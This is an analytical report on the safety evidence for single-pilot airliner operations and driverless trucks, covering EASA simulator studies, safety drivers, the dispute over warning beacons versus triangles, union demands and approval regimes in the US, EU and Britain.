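*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the A350 experiment. The pilot flying alone could call the captain back, but the captain was not supposed to act or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess. In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot diverted to another airport without waiting, and in 4 of those the crew later changed the airport. One pilot had chosen Lisbon after missing a notice that restricted landings there, and realised the mistake while briefing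 the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because a second alarm sounded.

The 15-minute rule did not work well either. Captains broke it in five of the nine runs with the sick passenger and in six of the nine with the hydraulic failures, though none of them had been asleep. A real captain who has just woken up to an emergency may be even less willing to sit and watch.

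However, the pilots flying alone all switched off the correct hydraulic pumps, and most found the workload manageable. The experiment also had no comparison group with two pilots on duty throughout, so it can't show how many of the mistakes a second pilot would have prevented. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation and flew about an hour further to a longer runway, despite a warning to land as soon as possible. The captains were back in their seats long before landing. Niedermeier and Buch could not tell whether these crews had made a mistake or a deliberate choice.

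*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the A320 experiment, which tested pilots who had really slept. The researchers planned for ten crews but struggled to recruit them. In the three flights with interrupted rest, the captain woke the first officer, and an engine caught fire about four minutes later. These crews pressed the fire button after an average of 1.0 minutes, compared with 0.9 for the two crews whose rest had ended normally. But one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs. With only three pilots, this result is consistent with anywhere from 1% to 91% of woken pilots feeling unfit to act.

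Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The conditions probably made this worse than usual, since the pilots had arrived at 3 a.m. after less than four hours' sleep on average and could not have coffee or food during the flight. Still, airlines do fly at night with tired crews, and the pilot flying alone must stay awake.

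### Why EASA could not find equivalent safety

Today, a pilot who falls ill has a colleague in the next seat. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 simulation in which colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to detect subtle incapacitation, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. They found no equipment that could match a human colleague, who can notice sweating or an odd remark and ask a question. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who fell ill at a random moment would wait an average of seven and a half minutes for the next visit, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

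The second pilot then has to wake up, and earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. An airliner at 480 knots covers 280 nautical miles in that time. In a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake, understand what is happening and put on an oxygen mask.

The researchers identified no technology or procedure that could fully replace cross-checking. Software could check some predictable actions, for example by detecting when a pilot is about to shut down the wrong engine. It would be less useful when the right decision is unclear, such as when choosing a diversion airport. Pilots can check their own work, but somebody who has misunderstood a situation will probably misunderstand it again.

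A pilot flying alone would also have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots average only a little over two hours between toilet visits. Simons and Maher (2025) raise the same concern in a medical paper and also point to the lack of reliable sensors. Simons appears to have worked on the EASA project too, so the paper may not be independent support.

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying the cruise with one pilot is as safe as flying it with two. EASA accepted this, but only for today's cockpit designs, and acknowledged that the research had limits. The simulators represented existing cockpits, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing to detect incapacitation or brief a waking pilot. The study therefore does not rule out that a future cockpit could be safe enough. But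 under the equivalent-safety test, the manufacturers have to provide the evidence, and withholding a system's details cannot count in its favour.

### From one pilot in the cruise to one pilot throughout

A companion report, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), considers airliners with only one pilot aboard from take-off to landing. One pilot can already fly some small jets, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for these jets, partly because they carry few people. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck therefore rule out simply extending the small-aircraft rules to airliners.

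A trained member of the cabin crew, an automated system or someone on the ground could replace the second pilot. A trained crew member would have to be on every flight and stay in practice. Someone on the ground would need a secure, reliable radio link. If they were responsible for several flights, they could also face long periods of boredom followed by a sudden emergency. Giving every flight its own ground pilot would offer no clear benefit over keeping that pilot in the cockpit.

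An airliner that relies on automation to stay safe with one pilot must also be able to fly with none. If the pilot collapses just before touchdown, the aircraft must take over almost immediately. If the pilot collapses at any other time, it must be able to choose an airport, fly there and land. The pilot would mostly watch, but would have to make a difficult decision at short notice when something unforeseen happened.

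US accident data for 1980 to 1989 record 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases, with 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. These figures show the danger of having no backup, but they predate emergency autoland, so they don't show how well a modern backup would work.

Less obvious impairment may be far more common. Pilots in the EASA project's survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would affect about one in 200 solo periods of two and a half hours. The survey did not define the term, and many respondents probably counted ordinary tiredness, so the estimate is rough at best.

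Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency has since moved its decision back from 2027. EASA now wants manufacturers to first prove "smart cockpit" technology, such as systems that monitor pilots' alertness, on flights that still have two pilots on duty. This order is sensible because if a monitor misses a drowsy pilot, the other pilot can notice, and engineers can learn from the miss.

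Manufacturers are still developing the technology. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) noted that Airbus's work on automatic taxiing and take-off was still at the research stage, with two pilots in the cockpit. Developers demonstrated AI systems for the cockpit in Cologne in September 2026 (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). The Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union that campaigns for two pilots on every airliner, argues in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure to reduce crews has not ended.

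The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The change took effect on 29 September 2026 (Myo Min Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). A German news report, *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026), gives widespread breaches of the operating conditions and fatal accidents as the reasons. These are old designs, so the decision is little guide to what modern automation could do. But it shows that flying with one pilot can lead to fatal accidents when safety depends on conditions that people ignore. Most of the captains in the A350 experiment similarly ignored the 15-minute rule.

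### The case for automation

Two pilots can also fail together. In 2005 the crew of Helios Airways flight 522 did not notice that the cabin pressure control was on the wrong setting. Both pilots passed out from lack of oxygen, a common-cause failure that having a second pilot did not protect against. The aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed in Greece, killing all 121 people aboard.

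Conventional software can now respond to that situation. *ATM Consideration*, from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), describes a system that has been on some Dassault jets since 2013. If the aircraft is on autopilot above 30,000 feet and the cabin pressure falls too far, the system turns the aircraft and brings it down to 15,000 feet. The Airbus A350 has a similar system, which first alerts the crew and acts if they do not respond.

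In 2020, Garmin, an American avionics maker, won approval for its Autoland emergency landing system on a small Piper aircraft. A passenger can turn it on by pressing a button, or it can turn on by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly. It compares nearby airports by distance, runway length, weather and fuel, announces the emergency by radio in a synthetic voice, then lands and stops the engine. Autoland uses written rules and conventional control software, so its success is not evidence that machine-learning systems can pilot aircraft.

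Autoland was first fully used in an emergency in December 2025, when a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado with two pilots and no passengers aboard. The pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but Autoland engaged automatically. They let it continue because of ice, mountains and uncertainty about what had caused the pressure loss, and it landed the plane safely near Denver. This was a real emergency in difficult weather, but the pilots could have taken over at any point, and a single success is consistent with a success rate as low as 5%.

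Autoland is an excellent last resort for a small aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed, since the alternative is usually a crash. An airliner with one pilot would need something much better. Autoland cannot follow controllers' instructions, so controllers have to clear other aircraft out of its way. It also depends on the aircraft still flying more or less normally, which United 232 did not.

Crews cause crashes even when nothing is wrong with the aircraft. In 2020 a Pakistan International Airlines crew approached Karachi too high and too fast, ignored several warnings and touched down with the landing gear up. They climbed away, but scraping along the runway had damaged both engines, and the aircraft crashed into a neighbourhood, killing 97 of the 99 people aboard and one person on the ground. Software that automatically broke off such an approach might have prevented the crash.

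But an airline can add software like that without removing a pilot. Accident records also exaggerate the advantage of automation because they include the flights that pilots crashed and leave out most of those they saved. A working group for the FAA estimated in 2013 that crews deal with a malfunction on about one in five normal flights. Most of these malfunctions are minor, and automation could handle many of them, but a manufacturer would have to show how well its system handles the rest.

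A human aboard can also be a danger. In 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. Supporters of automation can cite the crash as a reason to limit what a pilot can do, but it is also an argument against solo cruise, which would regularly leave one pilot alone for over two hours. EASA's requirements for a smart cockpit include protection against security threats.

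### Why a safety driver is an imperfect safeguard

A truck can stop, so it does not need a human who can keep it moving for hours. The main reason to have one aboard is to catch software errors during testing.

People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A safety driver has a similar job for a whole shift, and Uber's operator in the Tempe crash was watching television.

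The problem gets worse as the software improves. If a safety driver who covers 500 miles a day has to step in once every 10,000 miles, that is about once every 20 working days. At once every million miles, the driver may go eight years without having to step in.

Even an attentive driver has little time to react if the software fails to brake. Suppose a truck travelling at 65 mph normally begins braking 200 metres from a stopped car. Until then, the driver can't tell whether the software has missed the car or is about to brake. On a dry road, the truck needs 104 metres to stop, so the driver has 96 metres, or 3.3 seconds, to realise that the software hasn't braked and to brake hard. On a slippery road where the truck needs 183 metres, the driver has 0.6 seconds. A driver who always brakes earlier will avoid the crash, but engineers will then have to work out whether the software would have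 braked in time.

A safety driver also has to be extremely reliable to make poor software safe. Suppose the software makes an error once every 100,000 miles that would be fatal if nobody corrected it. A driver who catches 99% of these errors would still have one fatal crash every 10 million miles, about seven times the human rate of 1.5 per 100 million. To match the human rate, the driver would have to catch 99.85% of them.

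Developers can help safety drivers catch more errors with shorter shifts, cameras that detect when a driver looks away, and a second person in the cab. These measures don't guarantee safety, and TuSimple's truck had both a safety driver and an engineer aboard when it swerved into a barrier in Tucson. Safety drivers are still much better than nothing while the software is unproven, but the developer should measure how often and how quickly the drivers catch errors, for example by staging faults on a test track.

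### What remote staff can and cannot do

Remote staff can help a truck when its software detects that it needs help. They can look through its cameras, confirm that it may drive around a fallen branch, instruct it to pull over, call the police or send a mechanic. A truck that has stopped safely can stay there until they respond.

Remote staff are much less useful in the seconds before a crash. If the software has missed a stopped car, the car won't trigger a request for help. Someone watching the truck's video all the time might see the car, but they would have the same trouble staying alert as a safety driver, and the radio link would add a delay. At 65 mph, the truck travels seven metres in a quarter of a second, and if the connection dropped, it could travel the whole stopping distance before anyone braked. For this reason, Aurora and Waabi both leave the driving to the truck, and remote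 staff only advise it.

Advice can also be wrong, as when a Waymo assistant told a car that a school bus was not showing its stop signals. When a decision could kill someone, the truck should accept advice to be cautious more readily than advice to proceed.

Developers also have to plan for many trucks needing help at once. Suppose each truck in a fleet of 200 asks for help once every ten hours and each request takes five minutes. Two people could just about handle the average workload. But if a storm stopped 100 trucks at the same time, even four people would have 25 requests each, and the last trucks would wait two hours. Trucks stopped on a narrow shoulder should not wait that long, so the developer needs either more staff on call or trucks that can reach a safe place without advice.

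Nobody can put out a fire, secure a loose load or help an injured person by radio. In these situations, a driverless truck depends on how quickly someone can reach it, so a safety case for a remote stretch of West Texas should assume a longer wait than one for the outskirts of Dallas.

### Aurora's observers

When Aurora launched its driverless service on 1 May 2025, the driver's seat was empty, although an observer rode in the back on some trips. About two weeks later, the company moved the observer to the driver's seat. Paccar, which made the trucks, had asked for this because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora considered the observer unnecessary.

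The disagreement was more about the vehicle than the driving software. A safety case for driverless operation depends on brakes and steering that respond correctly to the software's commands, and the truck maker knows these parts better than the software developer does. Putting a person in the seat only partly addressed this concern, because a human uses much of the same braking and steering equipment and might be unable to help if it failed. The observer was also not expected to drive, so Aurora's safety case could not count this person as protection against a software error.

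Aurora's second-generation trucks, introduced in July 2026, run without an observer in the driver's seat, though a member of the roadside assistance team may still ride in the back. A single total of driverless miles does not show such differences, so a developer should separately report miles driven with someone ready to take over, with someone aboard who was not expected to drive, and with nobody aboard.

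## What truckers' and pilots' organisations asked for before deployment

Organisations that represent truck drivers and airline pilots have asked for crash data, independent reviews and tests in bad weather before companies rely on automated driving or flying. Some also want the law to keep a human on board whatever the evidence shows.

### OOIDA's requests

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) represents small trucking businesses and professional drivers. Its roughly 150,000 members own and operate more than 240,000 heavy trucks, or fewer than two each on average. A member could therefore lose their whole income to a driverless fleet that hauls freight more cheaply, or to a single crash. OOIDA warned in its comments on AI to the US Department of Transportation, published in full in Fleet News Daily's *OOIDA to USDOT on AI* (2024), that an accident caused by a driverless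 vehicle could injure or kill a trucker, or put them out of business.

The commenters asked for mandatory testing and crash reporting, with direct and easy public access to the results. US companies already have to report crashes of automated vehicles, but outsiders also need the mileage to calculate a crash rate. Reporting mileage would take little extra work, because the trucks already record it.

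OOIDA sent the department a longer list in October 2025. According to Land Line, OOIDA's own magazine, it asked for:

- safety claims that outsiders can test and audit before companies expand
- standard tests for bad weather and poor road surfaces
- crash records reliable enough for courts and policymakers
- comparisons with human drivers that take account of the conditions
- more openness with the public

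OOIDA also argued that regulators should rely on safety cases, validated scenario tests, clear measures and independent review, because ordinary road miles cannot rule out rare, severe crashes. Kalra and Paddock's calculations showed that OOIDA is right about the miles.

A standard bad-weather test would be especially useful because buyers and regulators can't compare developers while each company chooses its own tests. It could specify the rainfall, the water on the road and a target such as a dark, unlit car, then measure how far away the truck recognises the target. On a slippery road, a truck that recognised the car only at 150 metres would have to slow from 65 mph to about 58 mph to be able to stop in time.

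In March 2026 OOIDA opposed the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to set national rules for automated vehicles, because it would require companies to write a safety case but not require the government to check it. Land Line's *Don't take the driverless trucking company's word for it, OOIDA says* (2026) reports that OOIDA also objected that the bill would not require companies to disclose cyberattacks or take vehicles offline after one. Those requirements matter because an attacker who got into one truck might be able to reach every other truck with the same software.

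OOIDA makes a similar complaint about the electronic devices that log truckers' hours. In a letter of 4 December, described in Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA’s support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026), it objected that manufacturers certify these devices themselves without outside testing.

### The dispute over warning triangles

OOIDA's most specific objection is about what happens after a driverless truck stops. US rules give a driver ten minutes to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. The driver places two towards approaching traffic, about 10 and 100 feet from the truck, and the third 100 feet away in the other direction. If a curve or hilltop within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver must put a device farther out on that side, up to 500 feet away. In 2023 Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) to let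 driverless trucks use flashing lights mounted high on the cab instead.

OOIDA replied that the beacons would not work near a curve, and that the fault that stopped the truck might also cut power to its lights. If a truck had stopped in a lane just past a bend, a driver approaching at 70 mph might not be able to see it until 80 metres away. The car would need about 117 metres to stop, so even with a bright beacon it would hit the truck unless the driver could steer around it. A warning triangle 500 feet (152 metres) before the truck would give the driver enough room to stop, even if they noticed the triangle only while passing it.

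But a beacon can start flashing as soon as the truck stops. If 1,000 vehicles an hour are approaching, about 170 could pass in the ten minutes a driver has to set out the triangles. Beacons also spare people from walking along a highway, which is one reason the Institute for Safer Trucking supported the application.

Waymo and Aurora each submitted a study. Waymo's tested 48 drivers on a track in Virginia, and Aurora's recorded how more than 7,000 vehicles on Interstate 45 reacted to a stopped truck. FMCSA rejected the application in December 2024 and gave its reasons in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). In Waymo's daylight test after a curve, all 12 drivers in the triangle runs recognised the stopped truck, but only 9 of 12 did in the beacon runs. On Interstate 45, slightly more drivers reacted to beacons than to triangles overall, but fewer did in five of the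 eight settings. Neither study included a truck with no warning device, so drivers may have reacted to the truck itself. The agency also agreed with the objectors that a curve or hill could hide a beacon.

The beacons' worse result at the curve could be due to chance. If three of the 24 drivers were going to miss the truck with either device, all three would end up in the beacon runs 11% of the time. But the law requires applicants to show that an exemption would probably be at least as safe as the rule, and such a small test could not show that. If drivers notice a truck with triangles 90% of the time, showing that beacons are at most five percentage points worse would take about 450 drivers per device in each setting. Aurora's study averaged about 440, so its main weakness was probably the conditions it left out, such as clearly sharp curves, bad weather and trucks with no warning device.

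Aurora sued, and Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) reports that Aurora and Waymo argued they had far more data supporting beacons than the government had supporting triangles. Their argument is a good reason to study triangles properly, but it does not show that beacons warn drivers coming around a bend.

In October 2025 FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver, which it later renewed, and Aurora dropped its lawsuit. In April 2026 Aurora applied for a five-year exemption. According to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds?*, Aurora reported that 34 trucks had driven over 500,000 miles in the first three months of the waiver, with the beacons on for nearly ten hours and no reported crashes while they were in use. Ten hours without a crash is almost no evidence that the beacons are safe, because by the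 3/*N* rule it is consistent with a crash rate as high as one every 3.3 hours.

FMCSA granted the exemption in October 2026 to all companies that run Level 4 trucks and notify it first. It accepted that a beacon might not work on a truck lying on its side, but pointed out that triangles can fall over and that drivers may misplace them or not set them out at all. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), the agency had "no data suggesting" that beacons fail more often than triangles. FMCSA seems to have reversed the burden of proof, since in 2024 it wanted evidence that beacons were as safe as triangles.

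Aurora maintains that it showed beacons would probably be at least as safe. Companies must now report any crash that happens while a truck's beacons are on or should be (Hayek, 2026, *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*). These reports will be more useful if companies also report how long the beacons were on and how many stops were near curves.

Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van, had already challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court. On 5 October, the court refused to suspend them. That same day he asked it to reconsider, saying that a current Aurora employee had supplied internal documents about the company's operations and employee safety. Aurora asked the court to seal the documents.

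### The Teamsters' demand for a human operator

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, one of the largest US unions, wants a trained person behind the wheel. In 2025 it supported a Nevada bill, SB 395, that would have required a human safety operator in every commercial vehicle over 26,000 pounds. Hayek reports that the bill passed the state senate but failed in the assembly.

Teamsters California represents 250,000 workers in many industries, including truck drivers who could lose their jobs. Teamsters California (2026) announced on 5 August that it was suing the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had lifted its ban on heavy driverless vehicles in April. The union accuses the DMV of failing to consider the danger to other road users, but its main claim is that the DMV should have done an economic study. California agencies must do a full impact assessment if a rule's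 costs or benefits would exceed $50 million in a year. The DMV estimated the cost at $5.8 million and did not do one.

The union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs in the first year, or nearly $576 million including indirect costs, according to Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. It expects companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in the state on buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians. Since benefits also count towards the threshold, the union could win by showing that the rule would attract a lot of investment. If a driverless truck costs $300,000, companies would pass the $50 million threshold by buying about 170 for use in California. They may not buy that many in the first year, since Aurora's target for its whole fleet at the end of 2026 was 200.

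The two sides also disagree about jobs. The union warns that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 employees' jobs, and Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* reports that they could affect a similar number of self-employed drivers. These figures seem to cover nearly everyone who does the work, so they are an upper limit, not a forecast. According to the union, the DMV claimed that the rule would not eliminate a single job. That claim is plausible while companies are testing with safety drivers, but not once they remove them.

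William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the DMV had not rushed, because it spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions. His point answers the complaint about speed, but hearings cannot replace an assessment the law requires.

No court ruling was known as of early December 2026. Lockridge reported in August that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies permitted to test heavy trucks under the new rules. If the union wins, the judge could suspend the rules until the DMV completes the study. The study would help Californians judge the cost of the rules but would not show whether the trucks can detect a stopped car.

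### What pilots' unions want from AI

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) represents more than 80,000 pilots at 42 US and Canadian airlines, according to AVweb. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) represents pilots in Europe, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) represents pilots' associations worldwide. If airlines need fewer pilots, these organisations' members could lose jobs and bargaining power, and those still flying would be aboard when the automation failed.

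In December 2025 the pilots' federations ECA and IFALPA published a joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, which identifies data rights, limits on AI's role, and safety standards as three urgent challenges.

Airlines record flight data to monitor safety, and developers could train AI on it. ECA and IFALPA want this allowed only with pilots' collective consent, regulatory safeguards and an agreement that compensates the pilots. Compensation would not make aircraft safer, but protection from punishment might, because pilots who expect an employer to use their data against them have a reason to hide mistakes. They also want monitoring of pilots' eye movements, heart rate or brain activity to be voluntary. This could conflict with EASA's plans for a smart cockpit, since a system that detects drowsy pilots is of little use if they can opt out.

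The federations want AI to offer pilots options, explain how it selected them and show how confident it is. Pilots would choose what to do and could override any automation that acts on the AI's output. This makes sense for choosing a diversion airport, where the crew usually has several minutes, but not for collision avoidance, where pilots have about five seconds to begin following a single instruction. A neural network that compressed the ACAS X tables would break the federations' rule by issuing such instructions, even though pilots already accept them from conventional software.

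The federations also want regulators to certify AI to the same standards as other aircraft systems, and they consider "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions. EASA also wants AI to meet aviation's safety requirements, but its learning assurance relies mainly on evidence about a network's data, training and performance. A runway detector might therefore satisfy EASA even if nobody could explain each of its answers. The federations' request would be easier to meet if they specified how much explanation is enough.

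### Two pilots on every flight

ECA's *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2021) opposes smaller crews "currently", which leaves some room for evidence. It calls for regulators to analyse and resolve every safety risk before changing the rules, with help from outside experts, including airline pilots. It also says that nobody should consider smaller crews until automation is safer than two professional pilots, at least in situational awareness, communication and judgement. ECA asks why manufacturers don't add the new technology to two-pilot cockpits if it is ready. They should, because this would improve safety now and show how well the technology works while a second pilot can still correct it.

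Part of ECA's case can become a numerical target. Aviation doctors have traditionally accepted a 1% annual risk of incapacitation for airline pilots, or about one in a million per hour. According to ECA, having a second pilot reduces the risk of a fatal accident from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000, to about one in a billion per hour. On that basis, a system that replaced the second pilot could fail in no more than one takeover in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 takeovers without a failure, which is feasible in a simulator. The result would cover only the kinds of incapacitation the engineers simulated, and only one of the second pilot's jobs.

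In August 2025 IFALPA, the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) submitted a joint paper to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* cites EASA's conclusion about flying the cruise with one pilot, but goes further than EASA and argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot. The three federations also want any change to improve safety, not just maintain it.

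The three federations doubt that anyone could collect and validate data on how pilots cope with long periods alone. EASA's researchers had already begun to collect such data in simulators, though from far too few crews to settle the question. The federations argue more convincingly that regular solo flying could leave the next generation of captains less prepared, because first officers learn by working beside experienced captains. A better autopilot would not replace that experience, so an airline would have to provide it in some other way and test whether it worked.

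ALPA and IFALPA lead Safety Starts with 2, a public campaign for at least two pilots in the cockpit of every passenger aircraft. In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the ITF announced in December 2026 that it was joining the campaign. Unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers had voted in 2024 for the ITF to oppose any cut in crew requirements.

Ambrosi (2024), ALPA's president, argued in *Capt. Jason Ambrosi’s IAC Luncheon Remarks* that two incidents showed the need for two pilots. In 2023, a FedEx first officer landing in fog in Austin spotted another airliner on the runway and called for the crew to climb away. In 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet soon after take-off, and the two pilots landed it safely. Under the proposal to fly the cruise with one pilot, both pilots would still be at the controls during take-off and landing, so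 these incidents are better arguments against having only one pilot aboard.

One of ECA's examples, Qantas flight 72, is more relevant. In 2008, faulty data made the Airbus A330's flight computers push its nose down during cruise. If one pilot had been flying alone while the other slept, the sleeping pilot might have woken to an emergency like this.

### What would satisfy each request

| Request | Who asked | Kind of request | What would satisfy it |
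|---|---|---|---|
| Crash and performance data | OOIDA | Evidence | Regular public reports that include mileage |
| Bad-weather tests | OOIDA | Evidence | Published results from a common test |
| Fair comparisons with human drivers | OOIDA | Evidence | Crash rates for similar trucks on the same roads in similar conditions |
| Proof that beacons match triangles | OOIDA | Evidence | Trials on sharp curves and in rain, including trucks with no device |
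| AI that meets existing aviation standards | ECA and IFALPA | Evidence | Proof that it meets the failure limits, and an adequate explanation of its outputs |
| Independent review | OOIDA | Process | An outside assessor who sees the full safety case before launch |
| Economic study | Teamsters California | Process | A full assessment that the public can comment on |
| Consent to use pilots' data | ECA and IFALPA | Process | A collective agreement with safeguards |
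| An operator in every heavy truck | Teamsters | Permanent human presence | A law requiring one |
| Two pilots on every passenger flight | ALPA, IFALPA and ITF | Permanent human presence | Keeping two pilots |

Requests for evidence are useful because developers can meet them and because their systems can fail the tests. But a company or regulator can complete every step of a requested process and still approve a dangerous system, so the process has to give somebody the power to act on what it reveals. Pennsylvania's House, for example, has ordered a study of driverless vehicles that calls for input from commercial drivers and labour organisations, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* Lawmakers could still ignore the study's findings.

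No evidence could satisfy the unions' demand for a permanent human presence as they have worded it. Their serious argument for this wording is that people can deal with situations nobody thought to test. But the same argument would have kept a third crew member in every airliner. ALPA campaigned for one until a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots could fly the new airliners safely. Airline flying has become much safer since then. This shows that evidence can justify changing a crew requirement, though it does not show that one pilot would be enough.

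The Teamsters could make their demand testable by saying what evidence would allow the operator to leave. In about 400 days, 1,000 trucks with operators aboard could drive the 200 million miles needed to show parity with human drivers. If they had no fatal crashes, and engineers could show that the operators had not prevented any, the trucks would have matched human drivers' overall record before the operators left. Requiring operators permanently would keep putting another person at risk on every trip, even after the software had become safer than human drivers.

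### Job protection and regulators' findings

These organisations openly say that they are protecting jobs. Teamsters California calls driverless trucks an "existential threat" to its members' livelihoods, and OOIDA's safety comments also warn about displaced drivers. The companies have a financial interest too. Aurora needed the beacon exemption to expand without putting people in its trucks, and airlines could save money on pilots. These interests are a good reason to check both sides' evidence, but they don't make either side's argument wrong.

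Requests for crash data, bad-weather tests and independent review would clearly make sense even if nobody's job were at risk. The Truck Safety Coalition, which speaks for crash victims and their families, also opposed the beacon exemption, calling it "regulatory malpractice". Payment for pilots' data makes much less sense as a safety measure. Requiring two pilots in the cruise makes sense today, but a rule that no future evidence could change is hard to justify on safety grounds alone.

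The pilots' unions also support technology that does not replace pilots. AVweb reports that ALPA wants every airliner to have cockpit displays and alerts based on other aircraft's broadcast positions. ALPA stepped up this campaign after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Pilots' jobs do not depend on this equipment, so the campaign is some evidence that ALPA cares about safety for its own sake.

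Regulators have partly agreed with each group. EASA agrees with the pilots that nobody has shown one pilot in the cruise to be as safe as two, but it has not ruled out that better cockpits could change this. FMCSA accepted OOIDA's concern about curves in 2024 but approved the beacons in 2026.

California's DMV rejected the Teamsters' view that driverless trucks should stay off the state's roads, but it has acted against driverless cars. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the DMV called this an "imminent hazard", and that Waymo had already suspended its freeway service earlier that year. It also reports that Waymo accounted for 536 of the state's 572 reported autonomous-vehicle crashes in 2026, but this is weak evidence about safety without each company's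 mileage. The construction-zone finding is more relevant to trucks, which use different software but will meet roadworks on almost any long highway route. Developers should therefore have to show that their trucks can handle roadworks.

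## Checking the safety case, approving the system and watching it in service

In most of the United States, a developer can send a driverless truck onto the highway without showing its safety case to anyone outside the company. An aircraft maker cannot put an airliner into passenger service until a regulator has approved the design. Other approval systems fall between these two.

### Who has to agree before release

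| System | Who must agree | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Nobody outside the company | Nothing specific to the driving software |
| SELF DRIVE Act, if passed | Nobody outside the company | The safety case, but only if the government asks for it |
| California | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles | A description of the safety case, test miles and failure reports |
| European Union | A national approval authority | Documents, the company's safety management, and tests |
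| Britain, once its 2024 Act is fully in force | The government | Whether the vehicle drives safely and legally, and whether the company is fit to be responsible for it |
| Aircraft | An aviation regulator | The design, the safety analysis and the tests |

US vehicle makers themselves certify that their trucks meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can later investigate and order a recall. But no federal standard covers how well software drives. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed changing its brake standard for light vehicles to allow cars with no brake pedal. According to the law firm Covington's review *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), these cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but NHTSA called it "an independent question" whether the software brakes when it should. The truck brake standard has the same gap, so a truck could pass every brake test even if its software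 fails to brake for a stopped car.

NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary review programme, that month. Industry comments suggested few companies would have joined, and safety groups doubted that a voluntary programme would be enough. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

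The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system before the manufacturer could sell it. The manufacturer would give the case to the government only on request, which is the main objection of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA). A state could not ban a system whose manufacturer had written a safety case, so the Act would probably override much of California's permit system.

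In February, Representative Gus Bilirakis offered the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which would replace the bill's text. It lists elements that a safety case "may" include, such as how the company checks software updates, how it can return to an earlier version, and which warning signs would make it intervene. These three should be required, because without them a safety case covers the system only as first released.

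The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. It had only got as far as a subcommittee, according to Overdrive's *OOIDA warns against driverless-truck-tech 'self-certification,' part of new bill* (2026).

A separate highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, had much wider support. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers show that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones. Trucks carrying placarded hazardous materials would need a human operator aboard. Manufacturers would still self-certify, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a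 fed framework*.

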